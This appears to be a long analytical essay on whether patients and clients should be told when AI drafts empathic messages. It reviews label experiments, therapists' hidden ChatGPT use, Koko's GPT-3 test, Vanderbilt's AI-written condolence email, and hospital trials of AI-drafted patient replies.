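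The researchers expected patients to accept AI more readily for a refill than for a possible cancer, but they detected no difference in the label's effect between serious and routine topics. They suggest that patients had not yet formed views about where AI belongs. I would not put much weight on that explanation or on the null result. The study had one message per topic, the sample may have been too small to detect an interaction, and imagining a worrying scan result doesn't frighten people the way getting one does.

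Participants rated unlabelled replies about the same as replies under a clinician's name. The researchers infer that people assume a human author unless told otherwise, although they did not ask participants about this. They also take the preference for clinician labels as a sign that patients do not have automation bias. That does not follow, because the survey measured how much people liked a message, not whether they would check its content.

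### The notice that ranked first

In a follow-up survey, Duke asked the same people how they would want a clinic to tell them about the use of AI. The 893 participants ranked five notices, and 33 percent put this one first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". It was the shortest, and Duke decided to adopt it.

The notice names the doctor as the author and does not mention AI. That is fair when the doctor largely rewrote the reply, but misleading when the draft went out unchanged. San Diego's default line about automatic text and a doctor's review described the process better, provided the doctor had reviewed the draft. Duke's team wrote all five notices to keep patients comfortable, and patients ranking them would tend to pick the one that made them most comfortable.

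The main experiment did not test this wording either. Its AI label attributed the whole message to AI, so the 0.13-point drop is not the effect of the notice that Duke adopted. That effect is probably smaller, because the notice still includes the doctor's name, but the study did not measure it.

### The same words under another name

Psychologists have run a stricter version of the label test, in which everyone reads AI text and only the stated author changes. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers nine studies with 6,282 people. In the first, the researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. Participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds while their partner supposedly wrote back. They all then read a reply from GPT-4.

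People who believed a person had replied rated the reply as more empathic than people who believed AI had, with a standardized mean difference of 0.34. By the calculation used earlier, a randomly chosen reader from the first group would give a higher score than one from the second about 60 percent of the time. Across the studies, people also found the supposedly human replies more supportive and felt better after reading them. The effect remained with longer replies, longer waits and other language models.

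Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the opening study as a class project at Stanford, using a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The difference was 0.47 among the 272 participants with usable answers. The replication was small, but it gives no sign that the effect had faded by the end of 2025.

The label affects some parts of empathy more than others. Rubin and colleagues found that replies emphasizing shared feeling and care accounted for most of the effect. In Zhao's data, the label significantly affected ratings of feeling with the person and caring about them, but not ratings of understanding. This makes sense, because readers can check from the wording whether a reply reflects the facts of their situation. "I'm so sorry" is a statement about the writer's feelings, and a reader who learns that the writer was a program has good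 reason to stop believing it.

So the lower ratings do not clearly show a bias against AI, though researchers often call them that. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) say the lower ratings may reflect legitimate skepticism. They compared how GPT-4 and people, including trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line, replied to descriptions of good and bad personal experiences. Readers who did not know who had written the replies rated the AI 0.83 points more compassionate than the crisis volunteers on a five-point scale. When both replies were correctly labeled, the AI's lead fell to 0.38. Its lead over other people, whom the team had picked for writing compassionately, fell from 0.65 to 0.27.

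So the labels removed more than half of the AI's lead, a slightly larger share than at Duke. The studies' different designs may explain this. The Toronto raters saw the two labelled replies side by side, which invites a comparison between a person and a machine, and they judged compassion, which depends on what the writer feels. Duke's participants saw one reply, about a refill, a side effect or a scan, and rated their satisfaction with it.

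### A null result that may not be one

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) is the main dissenting study. The researchers collected advice to a friend facing a breakup, half written by people and half by GPT-4, and chose the 50 texts from each source that earlier readers had found most human. In their first experiment, with 641 participants, the AI's advice scored higher whichever author the label named, and the label had no significant effect on any measure. They conclude that perceptions of empathy depend much more on the wording than on beliefs about the author.

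In the study by Festor and colleagues, the AI's texts averaged 4.13 for overall quality when labelled as human-written and 3.91 when labelled as AI-written. The human texts averaged 3.64 and 3.52. These gaps are 0.22 and 0.12, compared with 0.13 in the Duke study. Festor and colleagues required a p-value below .01, and theirs was .038. The two studies differ more in whether a gap of this size counted as a finding than in the size of the gap.

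The researchers excluded almost a third of the participants in that experiment because they could not correctly recall what they had read about the author in the instructions. For the second experiment, with 500 participants, the researchers put the label on every page with an icon of a person or a robot. The AI label lowered the average rating of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 and of emotional empathy from 3.41 to 3.08. Emotional empathy here means the sense that the author shares the reader's feelings. The label's effects on the other two kinds of empathy were smaller and did not meet the strict threshold for statistical significance. The AI-written texts still scored higher for overall quality than the human-written ones.

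The two studies still differ in that Rubin's participants read a reply to something that had happened to them, while Festor's judged advice to an imaginary friend. Someone who wants comfort has more reason to care whether a person wrote the message. Festor and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people in medical or palliative care might be more reluctant to accept artificial empathy.

The review *AI-Generated Empathy* describes "two dueling effects": people rate AI's wording as more empathic, but rate wording as less empathic when they think AI wrote it. It adds that people still prefer human empathy when they can choose. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) tested this in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. They asked participants to imagine an event such as a father's sudden death, then let them choose a reply from one of two decks of cards,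 accurately marked "HUMAN" and "AI". In the first three studies people mildly preferred the human deck, picking it 57, 58 and 62 percent of the time, yet they rated the AI's replies higher.

### Doctors who say they use AI

A label on a message can also change what patients think of the doctor. Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, showed 1,030 American adults advertisements for fictitious family doctors. In one version the doctor used AI tools for diagnostics and therapy, and in the other the doctor never used them. The study is about medical decisions, not messages, but its measure of warmth includes empathy, sincerity and trustworthiness, which a kind message is supposed to convey.

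Participants rated the doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent, and were less willing to book an appointment, follow the treatment plan or come back. They also would not travel as far, wait as long or pay as much. The paper reports F statistics, which can be converted to standardized mean differences. For two groups of about equal size, the difference is roughly 2 × √(F ÷ N), where N is the number of participants. The F values of 38.5 for warmth, 57.3 for competence and 79.4 for willingness to book give differences of about 0.39, 0.47 and 0.56 standard deviations.

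The comparison exaggerates how much a real doctor would lose by disclosing AI use. According to the American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), 81 percent of American physicians now use AI in their practices, so a doctor who never does is unusual, and a promise never to use it may itself attract people. However, *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that used advertisements with no statement about AI as the baseline. Medical Economics reports that mentioning AI lowered ratings of competence, trustworthiness and empathy in that experiment too, even when the doctor used it only for administration.

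Readers of an advertisement also know nothing else about the doctor. In the focus groups behind *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, patients generally thought that learning that their doctor used AI would not change their opinion, and some pointed to years of personal contact. People are not very good at predicting their own reactions, so these answers don't refute the experiments. But a long relationship probably weakens the effect of a one-line AI disclosure at the bottom of a message, and none of the experiments included such a relationship.

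Cavalier and colleagues expect patients to care less about who wrote a reply as they get used to AI. The 2026 results do not yet support this, because the penalty was larger for participants under 45, who are presumably more used to AI. The researchers had not committed to this exploratory analysis in advance, and they ask readers to treat it with caution.

### Whether to tell patients

The case for telling patients rests on autonomy, their right to make informed decisions about their own care. Cavalier and colleagues argue that the source of medical information matters to care, and that clinicians, who already hold more power than patients, should not add to the imbalance by hiding how they work. The White House's non-binding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) states that people should know when an automated system is in use, even if it is only one input to a decision.

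This right has a practical use. An AI draft offered the San Diego patient a new dose of a weight-loss drug. A patient who knows that a model wrote the offer can ask whether the doctor has checked the dose. She has no reason to ask if she believes the doctor typed it, and she may also take the good wishes for her trip as a sign of how well the doctor remembers her.

The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby accepts transparency in principle but doubts that notices achieve it. As Cavalier and colleagues summarize her argument, a bare notice means little to patients, while an account of technical details, risks and benefits may overwhelm them. A patient who reads about "automated tools" in Duke's notice, for example, cannot tell which sentences came from the model or whether the doctor read them. Some patients will not take in even a bare notice. In the second experiment by Festor and colleagues,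 about one participant in six failed a check that asked what the label had been, despite the icon on every page.

This is a good objection to empty notices, but a notice would be useful if it truthfully told the patient that a model drafted the reply, that a named clinician checked the medical content, and how to reach that clinician. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* similarly calls for a responsible professional to remain identifiable when advice requires clinical judgment.

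A more serious drawback of disclosure is that patients may disregard good advice. Festor and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde in which people were less willing to follow medical advice even when they believed that AI had only helped to produce it. This reluctance could harm patients if the advice is sound, but it protects them if the advice contains an error that the doctor missed. Which happens more often depends on how good the drafts and the checking are, and readers' ratings don't measure either.

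Hospitals may be tempted to use satisfaction scores to decide whether to tell patients that AI wrote a message, because they can collect the scores cheaply. A summary of Rubin's work by Harvard's D3 institute, written for managers, warns that transparency "may pose a threat to engagement outcomes and quality scores". A manager who cares mainly about those scores would leave the notice out.

But the satisfaction scores alone would also justify deceiving patients. On Duke's estimates, nothing scored higher than AI text under a doctor's name. If satisfaction were all that mattered, the best policy would be to have AI write the message and tell the patient that the doctor wrote it. Nobody proposes this, so everyone in the debate already accepts that something other than satisfaction counts. Leaving the label off is a milder form of the same policy. If the Duke team is right that patients assume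 a human author, the extra 0.09 points for an unlabelled AI message come from a false belief.

People can want information that makes them less happy. According to eMarketer, 80 percent of people in a 2024 Deloitte survey wanted their doctor to tell them about AI use in their care. This is consistent with people giving lower ratings when they have just been told, just as most patients want to know their diagnosis even if it is bad news. Duke's researchers acknowledge that they inferred preferences from satisfaction and did not ask participants whether they wanted disclosure.

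Cavalier and colleagues rely on the scores more than their argument allows. They recommend disclosure partly because it reduced satisfaction only slightly. If patients have a right to know, even a full-point drop would not override it. Without that right, disclosure would lower satisfaction for no benefit, however small the drop. Still, given their finding, a hospital can't plausibly claim that a notice would ruin its relations with patients.

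The scores also don't measure the value of the empathy. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a philosophical reply to the view that AI empathy lacks value, points out that some people's dislike of psychologists does not make therapy worthless. By the same reasoning, a rating does not prove whether a message helped, whether it was a low rating with an AI label or a high rating without one.

Undisclosed AI use also affects how people receive messages written without it. Rubin and colleagues found that when participants suspected, without prompting from the researchers, that AI had helped with a reply presented as a person's, they rated it as less empathic. Zhao saw a similar tendency, but it was not statistically significant. Anat Perry, one of Rubin's coauthors, warned in a statement published by BFHU that "the more we rely on AI, the more our words risk feeling hollow". A doctor who writes every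 word to a frightened patient herself can lose credit because her colleagues don't disclose their AI use, and a survey about a single message would not identify that as the reason.

Cavalier and colleagues mention a compromise, letting each patient choose whether to receive information about AI. They call it ethically reasonable but hard to put into practice. The clinic would have to record each patient's choice and follow it for every message, and it would still have to decide whether to tell patients who never choose.

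## AI-written words in therapy, peer support and a condolence letter

Participants in the label experiments only had to score a reply. A therapy client may have spent months deciding to trust her therapist, and when she learns that a machine wrote one of the therapist's messages, she starts to wonder whether it wrote the earlier ones too.

Three cases differ mostly in how much the senders disclosed. Several therapists did not tell their clients they were using AI. The peer-support service Koko attached a note to its AI-assisted messages, according to its co-founder. An office at Vanderbilt University credited ChatGPT at the bottom of its condolence email. All three cases angered people, though not always for the same reason.

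### Therapists whose clients found out

Laurie Clarke's *Therapists are secretly using ChatGPT. Clients are triggered* (MIT Technology Review, September 2025) opens with a Los Angeles man called Declan. The connection was poor during an online session, so he suggested that he and his therapist turn off their cameras. The therapist shared his screen by mistake, and Declan watched him type what Declan was saying into ChatGPT and pick from its answers. Declan didn't mention this. For the rest of the session he read the suggestions before his therapist voiced them, and began offering them as his own insights, which the therapist confirmed.

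Declan raised it at their next session, which he still had to pay for. The therapist cried and said he had felt they were no longer making progress and had looked for answers elsewhere.

A woman called Hope messaged her therapist after her dog died. The reply was consoling, but it still began with a line from a chatbot introducing the text as a more human and heartfelt version. The therapist apologized and said she had wanted help with what to say because she had never had a pet. Hope, who was in therapy partly because she found it hard to trust people, felt betrayed.

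The third client was Clarke herself. An email from her therapist pleased her until she noticed an unfamiliar font, a lot of dashes and point-by-point replies. The therapist confirmed that she had used AI, but said she used it only to dictate longer emails. Clarke still couldn't tell how much of the sentiment was the therapist's, or whether her own very personal email had gone into ChatGPT.

The three therapists used AI for different parts of their work. Declan's used it to help decide what to ask next and how to interpret the answer. Hope's used it for the consolation. Clarke's said she used it only for the typing, which Clarke had no way to check. In each case the client detected the AI use, and the therapist then answered for it in a private conversation with the client.

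### Whether clients could have noticed

Two of these discoveries depended on a slip. *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) tested how readers do without one by comparing GPT-4 with 13 professionals, most of them clinical psychologists. The lead author wrote 18 scenes from couple therapy, and the professionals wrote the therapist's replies. They had a month and knew they were competing with ChatGPT. Each covered nine scenes, and colleagues in the other half of the group voted for the best entries. The researchers chose among several GPT-4 replies in the same way. The professionals were much stronger opponents than volunteer doctors on Reddit.

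In March 2024 the researchers showed the winning replies to 830 American adults. For each scene, a participant read either the therapist's reply or GPT-4's, chosen at random, then rated it and guessed who had written it. Participants attributed 56.1 percent of the therapists' replies and 48.8 percent of GPT-4's to a therapist, a difference of only about seven points.

Readers' accuracy varied widely between scenes. In one, 77.8 percent recognized the therapist's reply. In another, 33.2 percent did, so about two thirds thought a machine had written the therapist's reply. Readers were clearly responding to something in the text, but it often did not indicate who wrote it.

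The evaluators in the medication study described earlier spotted nearly every ChatGPT reply, but they read 70 of them. A therapy client is somewhere in between. She may not know how chatbots write, but she knows how her therapist writes, which is how Clarke caught her therapist using AI.

Participants also rated each reply on five statements, including whether it was caring and whether a good therapist would say it, for a total between 5 and 35. GPT-4 averaged 27.7 and the therapists 26.1. Hatch and colleagues report this as a large effect, with a standardized difference of 1.63. But individual ratings in their statistical model vary by about 3 points, and dividing the 1.6-point gap by that spread gives roughly 0.5, a moderate effect.

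GPT-4 also had help from its prompt, which defined at length the qualities that participants would score, and its replies were nearly twice as long. The researchers had software classify the replies by tone. On this measure, GPT-4's lead on empathy shrank from 0.75 to 0.25 standard deviations after they adjusted for length and word types, and the remaining lead could easily be due to chance.

Readers' beliefs about the author went with much bigger differences in the scores:

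| Who wrote the reply | Average score when readers guessed a therapist | Average score when readers guessed ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist | 28.8 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4 | 30.0 | 25.5 |

Participants rated replies about five points lower when they believed a machine had written them. Most of this gap probably arose because participants who disliked a reply then guessed that a chatbot wrote it. They rated each reply before guessing, and nobody assigned their beliefs at random. The gap is around 1.8 standard deviations, about five times the effect that Rubin and colleagues found when they assigned the label themselves.

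Nothing suggests that readers have become better at telling newer models' writing from therapists' writing. A client who reads a single well-edited message has to rely on her therapist to tell her whether AI was used.

### What professional bodies ask of therapists

In 2023 the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Urges Caution About Incorporating AI Into Clinical Practice* described AI in psychiatry as an area with little or no regulatory guidance. Psychologists and counselors in several countries now have guidance that covers most of what went wrong in Declan's case.

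In its January 2024 *Recommendations for Practicing Counselors and Their Use of AI*, an American Counseling Association working group tells counselors to inform clients clearly about any AI tools used in their counseling, explain the purpose, and obtain explicit consent. It also warns against relying on AI so much that the relationship with the client is no longer central.

Professional bodies disagree about when a therapist needs consent to use AI. The Australian Psychological Society's *Using AI in psychological practice* describes a strict rule, under which a psychologist needs written consent before using any tool that involves client data, influences clinical decisions or adds to the client's records. The consent has to name the tool, and agreeing to "AI" in general is not enough, because software that takes notes carries different risks from software that suggests treatment. Clients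 can withdraw consent later.

The New Zealand Psychologists Board's *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2026) set a higher threshold for consent. Psychologists should obtain it when AI plays "a substantial role" in analyzing a person's information, in assessment or diagnosis, or in choosing treatment. Declan's therapist clearly met that threshold. Hope's case is harder to judge, because a few kind sentences about a dog are not an assessment or a treatment choice. The board also expects psychologists to use AI transparently, to give people enough information to make an informed decision, and not to disadvantage anyone who refuses. A message that hid its origin was not transparent, even if it needed no consent form.

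The therapists took their greatest risk with confidentiality. The board wants psychologists to use a tool only when it is clear that the tool will protect confidential information and that nobody will use that information for other purposes, such as training a model. It adds that a psychologist who faces a complaint cannot plead ignorance of how the tool used the data. Declan's therapist was typing disclosures into ChatGPT as Declan made them. Their safety depended on the account, its settings and the therapist's contract with the company, and Declan never had the chance to ask about these.

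The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Guidance for AI in the Professional Practice of Health Service Psychology* (2025) also puts patient safety, privacy and competence first. New Zealand's guidelines are not binding by themselves, but a disciplinary body may use them to judge a psychologist's competence. Under the guidelines, psychologists are accountable for any AI output they choose to use. Illinois has banned therapeutic communication by AI.

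### Testing the therapists' defense

Declan's therapist said he was stuck, and therapists who are stuck are supposed to get help. They regularly take difficult cases to a supervisor or colleague, and clients generally accept this. Why is using ChatGPT different?

Consulting ChatGPT differs from consulting a supervisor, partly because a supervisor has a duty of confidentiality too. A therapist who consults a colleague between sessions also has time to decide whether the advice suits the client. Declan's therapist was choosing lines from ChatGPT while Declan was still talking, which left little attention for listening. He checked the suggestions poorly, since Declan repeated them and the therapist took this as progress. Gemma Sharp, the lead expert on the Australian guidelines, worries that clinicians will start to rely on the technology instead of their own judgment. Most of the objection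 would have disappeared if the therapist had told Declan that he wanted to try ChatGPT between sessions and asked permission.

Hope's therapist has a more sympathetic defense, since she had never lost a pet, wanted to be kind, and worried about getting the words wrong. Plenty of people have looked up what to write in a condolence card. But therapists help people through divorces, addictions and bereavements they haven't experienced themselves, by asking about them. She could have written, more clumsily than the chatbot but truthfully, that she had never had a dog and would like to hear about this one.

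A third defense, suggested by studies like Hatch's, is that the AI's words are better. They may be, on average, to strangers reading about an invented couple. But in the table above, GPT-4's replies scored highest with readers who thought a therapist had written them. A therapist who secretly sends such messages is relying on the client never finding out, which becomes less likely with every message.

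### Koko's test of GPT-3

Koko is a nonprofit that passes messages between strangers who are having a hard time. *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*, by Edwards in Ars Technica, explains that a person on the chat platform Discord writes to a bot, which asks some multiple-choice questions and forwards the problem anonymously to another user, who writes a short reply. For a few days in October 2022, the person replying could have GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, write the reply instead, and could then edit, send or reject it. Hospitals later adopted the same arrangement of AI draft and human review, but Koko's reviewers were volunteers who might also be struggling.

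Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, revealed the test on January 6, 2023, in a Twitter thread saying Koko had provided mental health support to about 4,000 people. Koko had used GPT-3 to help with about 30,000 messages. Recipients rated those messages significantly higher than the ones people wrote alone, and response times fell by half, to well under a minute. Koko still dropped the feature, because "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work," Morris wrote. "Simulated empathy feels weird, empty," he added.

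Thousands of readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived distressed people and told them afterward. According to New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023), Koko had served more than two million people by its own count, most of them adolescents. Critics objected that nobody had obtained informed consent and that no institutional review board, a committee that protects research participants, had reviewed the plan.

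Morris said that they had misread the thread. He told Gizmodo (*A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*) that the "people" who found the messages empty were himself and his team. He said that Koko had explained the feature when users signed up, and that each assisted reply arrived with the words "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". He also tweeted that the feature was opt-in and that "everyone knew" about it.

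If that is right, the thread's most quoted line is wrong, or at least does not describe the recipients, who saw the note and still rated the AI-assisted replies higher. This would fit the Duke survey, in which AI text with an honest label did slightly better than doctors' text. It would also mean that Koko withdrew a feature its users rated highly because the staff found the messages sterile. In Fast Company's *People are using AI for therapy*, Morris later said that such replies seemed right when he read them, "but I don't feel supported".

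But the note was weak evidence that recipients understood AI had helped write the messages. Koko Bot was already the name of the program that asked them questions and delivered their messages, so a teenager could easily read "in collaboration with Koko Bot" as a reference to the delivery service. Koko also introduced itself on the same server by promising to connect users with "real people who truly get you". The note was true, but recipients could still have believed that a person had written the message alone, and nobody reported checking.

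The opt-in defense has a similar gap. The volunteer who was replying chose whether to use GPT-3. The person who had asked for help received, at best, an explanation at sign-up and a note on the finished message, neither of which let them refuse.

The ratings are the best argument for the feature, and they come from people who had really asked for help, which isn't true of any of the 15 studies in the earlier review. But volunteers decided when to use GPT-3, so the assisted and unassisted replies may have gone to different kinds of problems. The assisted replies also came faster, and someone in distress may press "good" because a reply came within a minute.

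Morris had a better legal case on ethics review than his critics allowed. He told Business Insider that a university study of this kind would be "exempt", as *Hidden use of ChatGPT in online mental health counseling raises ethical concerns* recounts, and that Koko had merely explored a product feature. Ars Technica and Gizmodo had to correct stories that overstated the law. The federal consent rule that Ars Technica had cited covers only federal research projects, and Koko's was not one. But university researchers normally ask a review board for the exemption rather than granting it themselves, and the board can ask whether recipients will understand the note.

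The medical ethicist Art Caplan, of New York University, called the facts "somewhat murky" but said that if users did not know, the test was highly unethical. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, told Gizmodo that people seeking help with their mental health are vulnerable, so anyone trying something outside standard care should "overly disclose" it. That seems the right standard, and Koko did not meet it even by Morris's account.

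Morris answered for all this in public, mostly alone. Koko describes its helpers as neither therapists nor counselors, so no licensing board had anything to examine. In Koko's *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023), Morris thanked the critics, defended the feature as something like a suggested birthday greeting that the sender can adapt, and said that Koko's clinical advisory board would discuss seeking review for future work. He also told Gizmodo that he should not have tried to discuss it on Twitter. That is an unfortunate lesson because, as Torous pointed out in the same article, failed experiments in this industry usually go unpublished, and the outcry gave other companies a reason to keep theirs unpublished too.

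### The Vanderbilt email

In the third case, the senders disclosed that they had used AI. In February 2023 a gunman at Michigan State University killed three students and injured five. On February 16 the equity, diversity and inclusion office of Peabody College, Vanderbilt's school of education in Nashville, emailed its community about the shooting. Associate dean Nicole Joseph, assistant dean Hasina Mohyuddin and a graduate assistant signed the email. Entrepreneur quotes the line at the bottom: "Paraphrase from OpenAI's ChatGPT AI language model, personal communication, February 15, 2023."

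Scholars cite private letters and conversations this way. The office had apparently tried to follow academic practice, and the student newspaper got the story from the citation.

The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* (2023) describes an email, signed by three people, that said little specific to the shooting. The email mentioned Peabody once and otherwise contained nothing specific to Vanderbilt. It urged readers to build a safe and inclusive environment, and it referred to "recent Michigan shootings", though there had been only one.

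The students objected to the use of ChatGPT itself, as there had been no deception. Laith Kayat, whose younger sister attended Michigan State, called it "disgusting". Bethanie Stauffer, a recent graduate, saw a "sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write about community "because you can't be bothered to reflect on it yourself". Samuel Lu found it hard to take the message seriously when the sender had not taken the time to put genuine feelings into words. Joseph Sexton asked whether the office would do the same after the death of a Vanderbilt student, and noted that students who used ChatGPT this way would be presumed to be cheating.

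Most of these complaints are about effort, which none of the guidance for therapists covers. Morris had offered the same explanation in his thread a few weeks earlier. He wrote that a chatbot spends no time thinking about you, so a reply it generated in three seconds feels less meaningful, much as an e-card does beside a card that somebody went out to buy. Effort matters less in a reply about medication, because the patient can use correct information however little work went into it. But the recipients of a condolence letter already know what happened, and the letter is meant to show them that someone stopped to think about it.

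Universities were sending out boilerplate long before ChatGPT. Press offices draft statements for presidents who barely read them, and no one has to step down. One student, Jackson Davis, thought that administrators everywhere issue empty statements, and called the email "more of a mask-off moment" than a revelation. Some of the anger was surely about official condolences in general, and ChatGPT gave people a reason to express it. But a press officer who drafts a statement has at least read the news and would probably have known how many shootings there were.

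Joseph apologized on February 17, standing by the message of inclusivity but saying that using ChatGPT to speak for a community "in a time of sorrow" contradicted the college's values. The next day the college's dean, Camilla Benbow, announced that Joseph and Mohyuddin would step back from their positions during a review. In The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Peabody EDI deans to temporarily step back following ChatGPT-crafted message* (2023), Benbow apologized for a message that had "missed the crucial need for personal connection and empathy". She said she and other administrators had not known about the email beforehand, and told CBS News that it had skipped the usual "multiple layers of review".

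According to this explanation, the failure was the lack of review. More reviewers would probably have caught the letter's mention of extra shootings, but they would not have addressed Lu's objection unless one of them had refused to send an AI-written condolence at all.

The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Chancellor Diermeier calls ChatGPT-crafted response to MSU shooting unfortunate* (2023) quotes Chancellor Daniel Diermeier as saying that faculty and staff are instructed not to use AI for messages to the community. Both deans returned to work on April 11, a little over seven weeks after they had stepped back, according to the newspaper's *Peabody EDI deans Nicole Joseph, Hasina Mohyuddin reinstated after utilizing ChatGPT* (2023). Benbow said she was confident that the college had addressed the issues, but did not say what they were. Lu thought the punishment was appropriate and saw no point in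 extending it.

Joseph and Mohyuddin faced worse consequences for an email that credited AI than any of Clarke's therapists did for using it secretly. The next administrator who struggles to write after a tragedy can see that it would have been safer to leave off the last line, which gave the credit. The Hustler ran the email through OpenAI's detection tool, which rated it as likely AI-generated, but OpenAI warned that the tool caught only 26 percent of AI-written text. A ban on AI condolences therefore works mainly against people who admit to using AI.

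## Hospital trials of AI-drafted replies to patients

A few months after the Vanderbilt email, several American hospitals gave their doctors and nurses the option of using software that drafts replies to patients. The record system logged who used it. In the first trials, clinicians ignored most of the drafts and saved little or no time, but many said the work felt lighter.

### The San Diego trial

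Among these hospitals, only UC San Diego decided at random who got the drafts first. Tai-Seale and colleagues invited 122 primary care physicians to take part in the summer of 2023, and 52 volunteered. The researchers gave 25 of them drafts immediately and made the other 27 wait three weeks. The 70 who had not volunteered carried on as before.

The waiting group is useful because people who sign up for a trial may start working differently just because they have joined. If the waiting volunteers change too, the drafts can't have caused that change.

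The researchers timed 10,679 replies. Reading time ran from opening the patient's message to clicking a reply button, so it included any time spent reading the draft. Writing time ran from that click to sending. The table shows medians for the three weeks before the trial and for weeks 1 to 3 and 4 to 6 of the trial.

| Group | Reading (seconds) | Writing (seconds) | Reply length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
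| Drafts from week 1 | 26, 31, 31 | 70, 60, 65 | 214, 304, 276 |
| Drafts from week 4 | 25, 29, 32 | 71, 64, 71 | 276, 252, 287 |
| No drafts | 21, 22, 23 | 58, 56, 60 | 210, 211, 212 |

With all three groups in one statistical model, access to drafts raised reading time by 21.8 percent (95 percent interval 5.2 to 41.0) and made replies 17.9 percent longer (10.1 to 26.2). Writing time fell by 5.9 percent, which could easily be chance, since the interval runs from a 16.6 percent fall to a 6.2 percent rise. The 20 percent saving that the team had hoped for is therefore unlikely. A doctor who spent 26 seconds reading and 70 writing would spend about six more seconds reading and four fewer writing.

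The headline figure makes the rise in reading time look more certain than it is. The waiting group's median rose from 25 to 29 seconds before those doctors had seen any drafts, and then only to 32 once they had. Tai-Seale and colleagues attribute the increase to having two texts to read, and perhaps to doctors checking the drafts for invented facts. Both explanations are plausible, but some of the increase seems to have come from joining the trial.

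The evidence for longer replies is stronger, because the waiting group's replies got longer only after the drafts arrived. The estimate also averages over every reply, including those where the doctor ignored the draft, so the effect on replies that started from a draft was probably larger. Patients got longer replies, while doctors spent about the same amount of time on them. The researchers suggest that the extra text may be the personal touches that patients value, but they did not ask any patients.

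### How many drafts clinicians used

The San Diego paper does not report how often doctors chose the draft. Other hospitals published rates from 12 to 58 percent, and much of that variation comes from differences in what each team counted.

At Stanford, Garcia and colleagues gave drafts to 162 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other clinicians in primary care and gastroenterology for five weeks in July and August 2023. They compared the results with the same clinicians' work in an earlier five-week period and had no control group. The average clinician used 20 percent of their drafts, but that average counts a pharmacist with 17 drafts as much as a nurse with 190. Clinicians used about 1,400 of all 9,621 drafts, or 14 percent.

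*Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports the lowest rate of use. Between September 2023 and March 2024, GPT-4 wrote 21,323 drafts for nine clinics in the University of Colorado's health system, and staff used 2,596 of them, or 12 percent. That percentage is a share of all the drafts, probably including many for messages that nobody answered.

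The share of drafts that clinicians use can depend heavily on whether unanswered messages are counted. Mandal and colleagues (2025) report in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* that 80 percent of messages at NYU Langone Health in New York got no response. The system wrote drafts for those messages too. The study covered more than 55,000 messages over ten months, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, and clinicians chose the draft in 19.4 percent of the cases where they saw one. If half of Colorado's messages needed no reply, its 12 percent would become 24 percent of replies, above NYU's rate.

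The highest figure comes from Groningen, where Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues studied 919 replies by 100 clinicians in 14 specialties between March and June 2024. Clinicians clicked on the draft for 58 percent of replies, but in more than half of those cases they deleted or rewrote so much that less than a tenth of the words matched. The researchers suspect that some had clicked the wrong button. Clinicians kept more than a tenth of the draft in 227 replies, or 25 percent of the total, which is much closer to the American rates.

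Clinicians in Groningen all worked with the same prompts, but their use of the drafts varied widely by specialty. Neurologists started from the draft 95 percent of the time and oncologists 21 percent. The researchers didn't ask why, but they suggest that a generic prompt suits some kinds of question better than others.

Better prompts may help, though the evidence is mixed. At NYU, use of the drafts rose from 12 to 20 percent, particularly among physicians, as the team refined its prompts. At UW Health, where Hu and colleagues put total use at 17.5 percent, a new prompt reduced thumbs-down ratings but did not change how often clinicians used the drafts. Use there later reached 35.8 percent, after 17 nurses had joined the original 27 physicians.

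Nurses were also the most enthusiastic users in Colorado. Eleven of the 12 nurses surveyed said the drafts made it easier to express empathy in writing, compared with 18 of 43 physicians and advanced practice clinicians. Respondents also rated how likely they were to recommend the tool. Subtracting the percentage of critics from the percentage of fans gives a score between −100 and 100. Nurses scored 58, medical assistants −29, and physicians and advanced practice clinicians −43.

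English and colleagues think the reason may be that physicians get the more complicated messages, which are harder for the model. Nine of the 12 nurses also said the drafts let them handle more messages without forwarding them. This saves work for the doctors who would have received those messages, but timing the nurses' replies would not capture it.

The Stanford results do not fit a simple rule about nurses, though. On the same kind of score, the ten gastroenterology nurses gave the tool 50 and the five primary care nurses gave it −60. With groups this small, one or two opinions could move either score a long way. The seven pharmacists, who used 44 percent of their drafts in primary care, gave it 71.

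### Where the time went

The Groningen log shows most clearly why using a draft did not speed up replies. The times in this table are medians, so the parts do not add up exactly to the totals.

| How the clinician replied | Replies | Reading (seconds) | Writing (seconds) | Total (seconds) | Words sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank reply | 390 | 34 | 88 | 157 | 34 |
| Draft, under a tenth kept | 302 | 54 | 100 | 171 | 37 |
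| Draft, a tenth or more kept | 227 | 53 | 74 | 153 | 54 |

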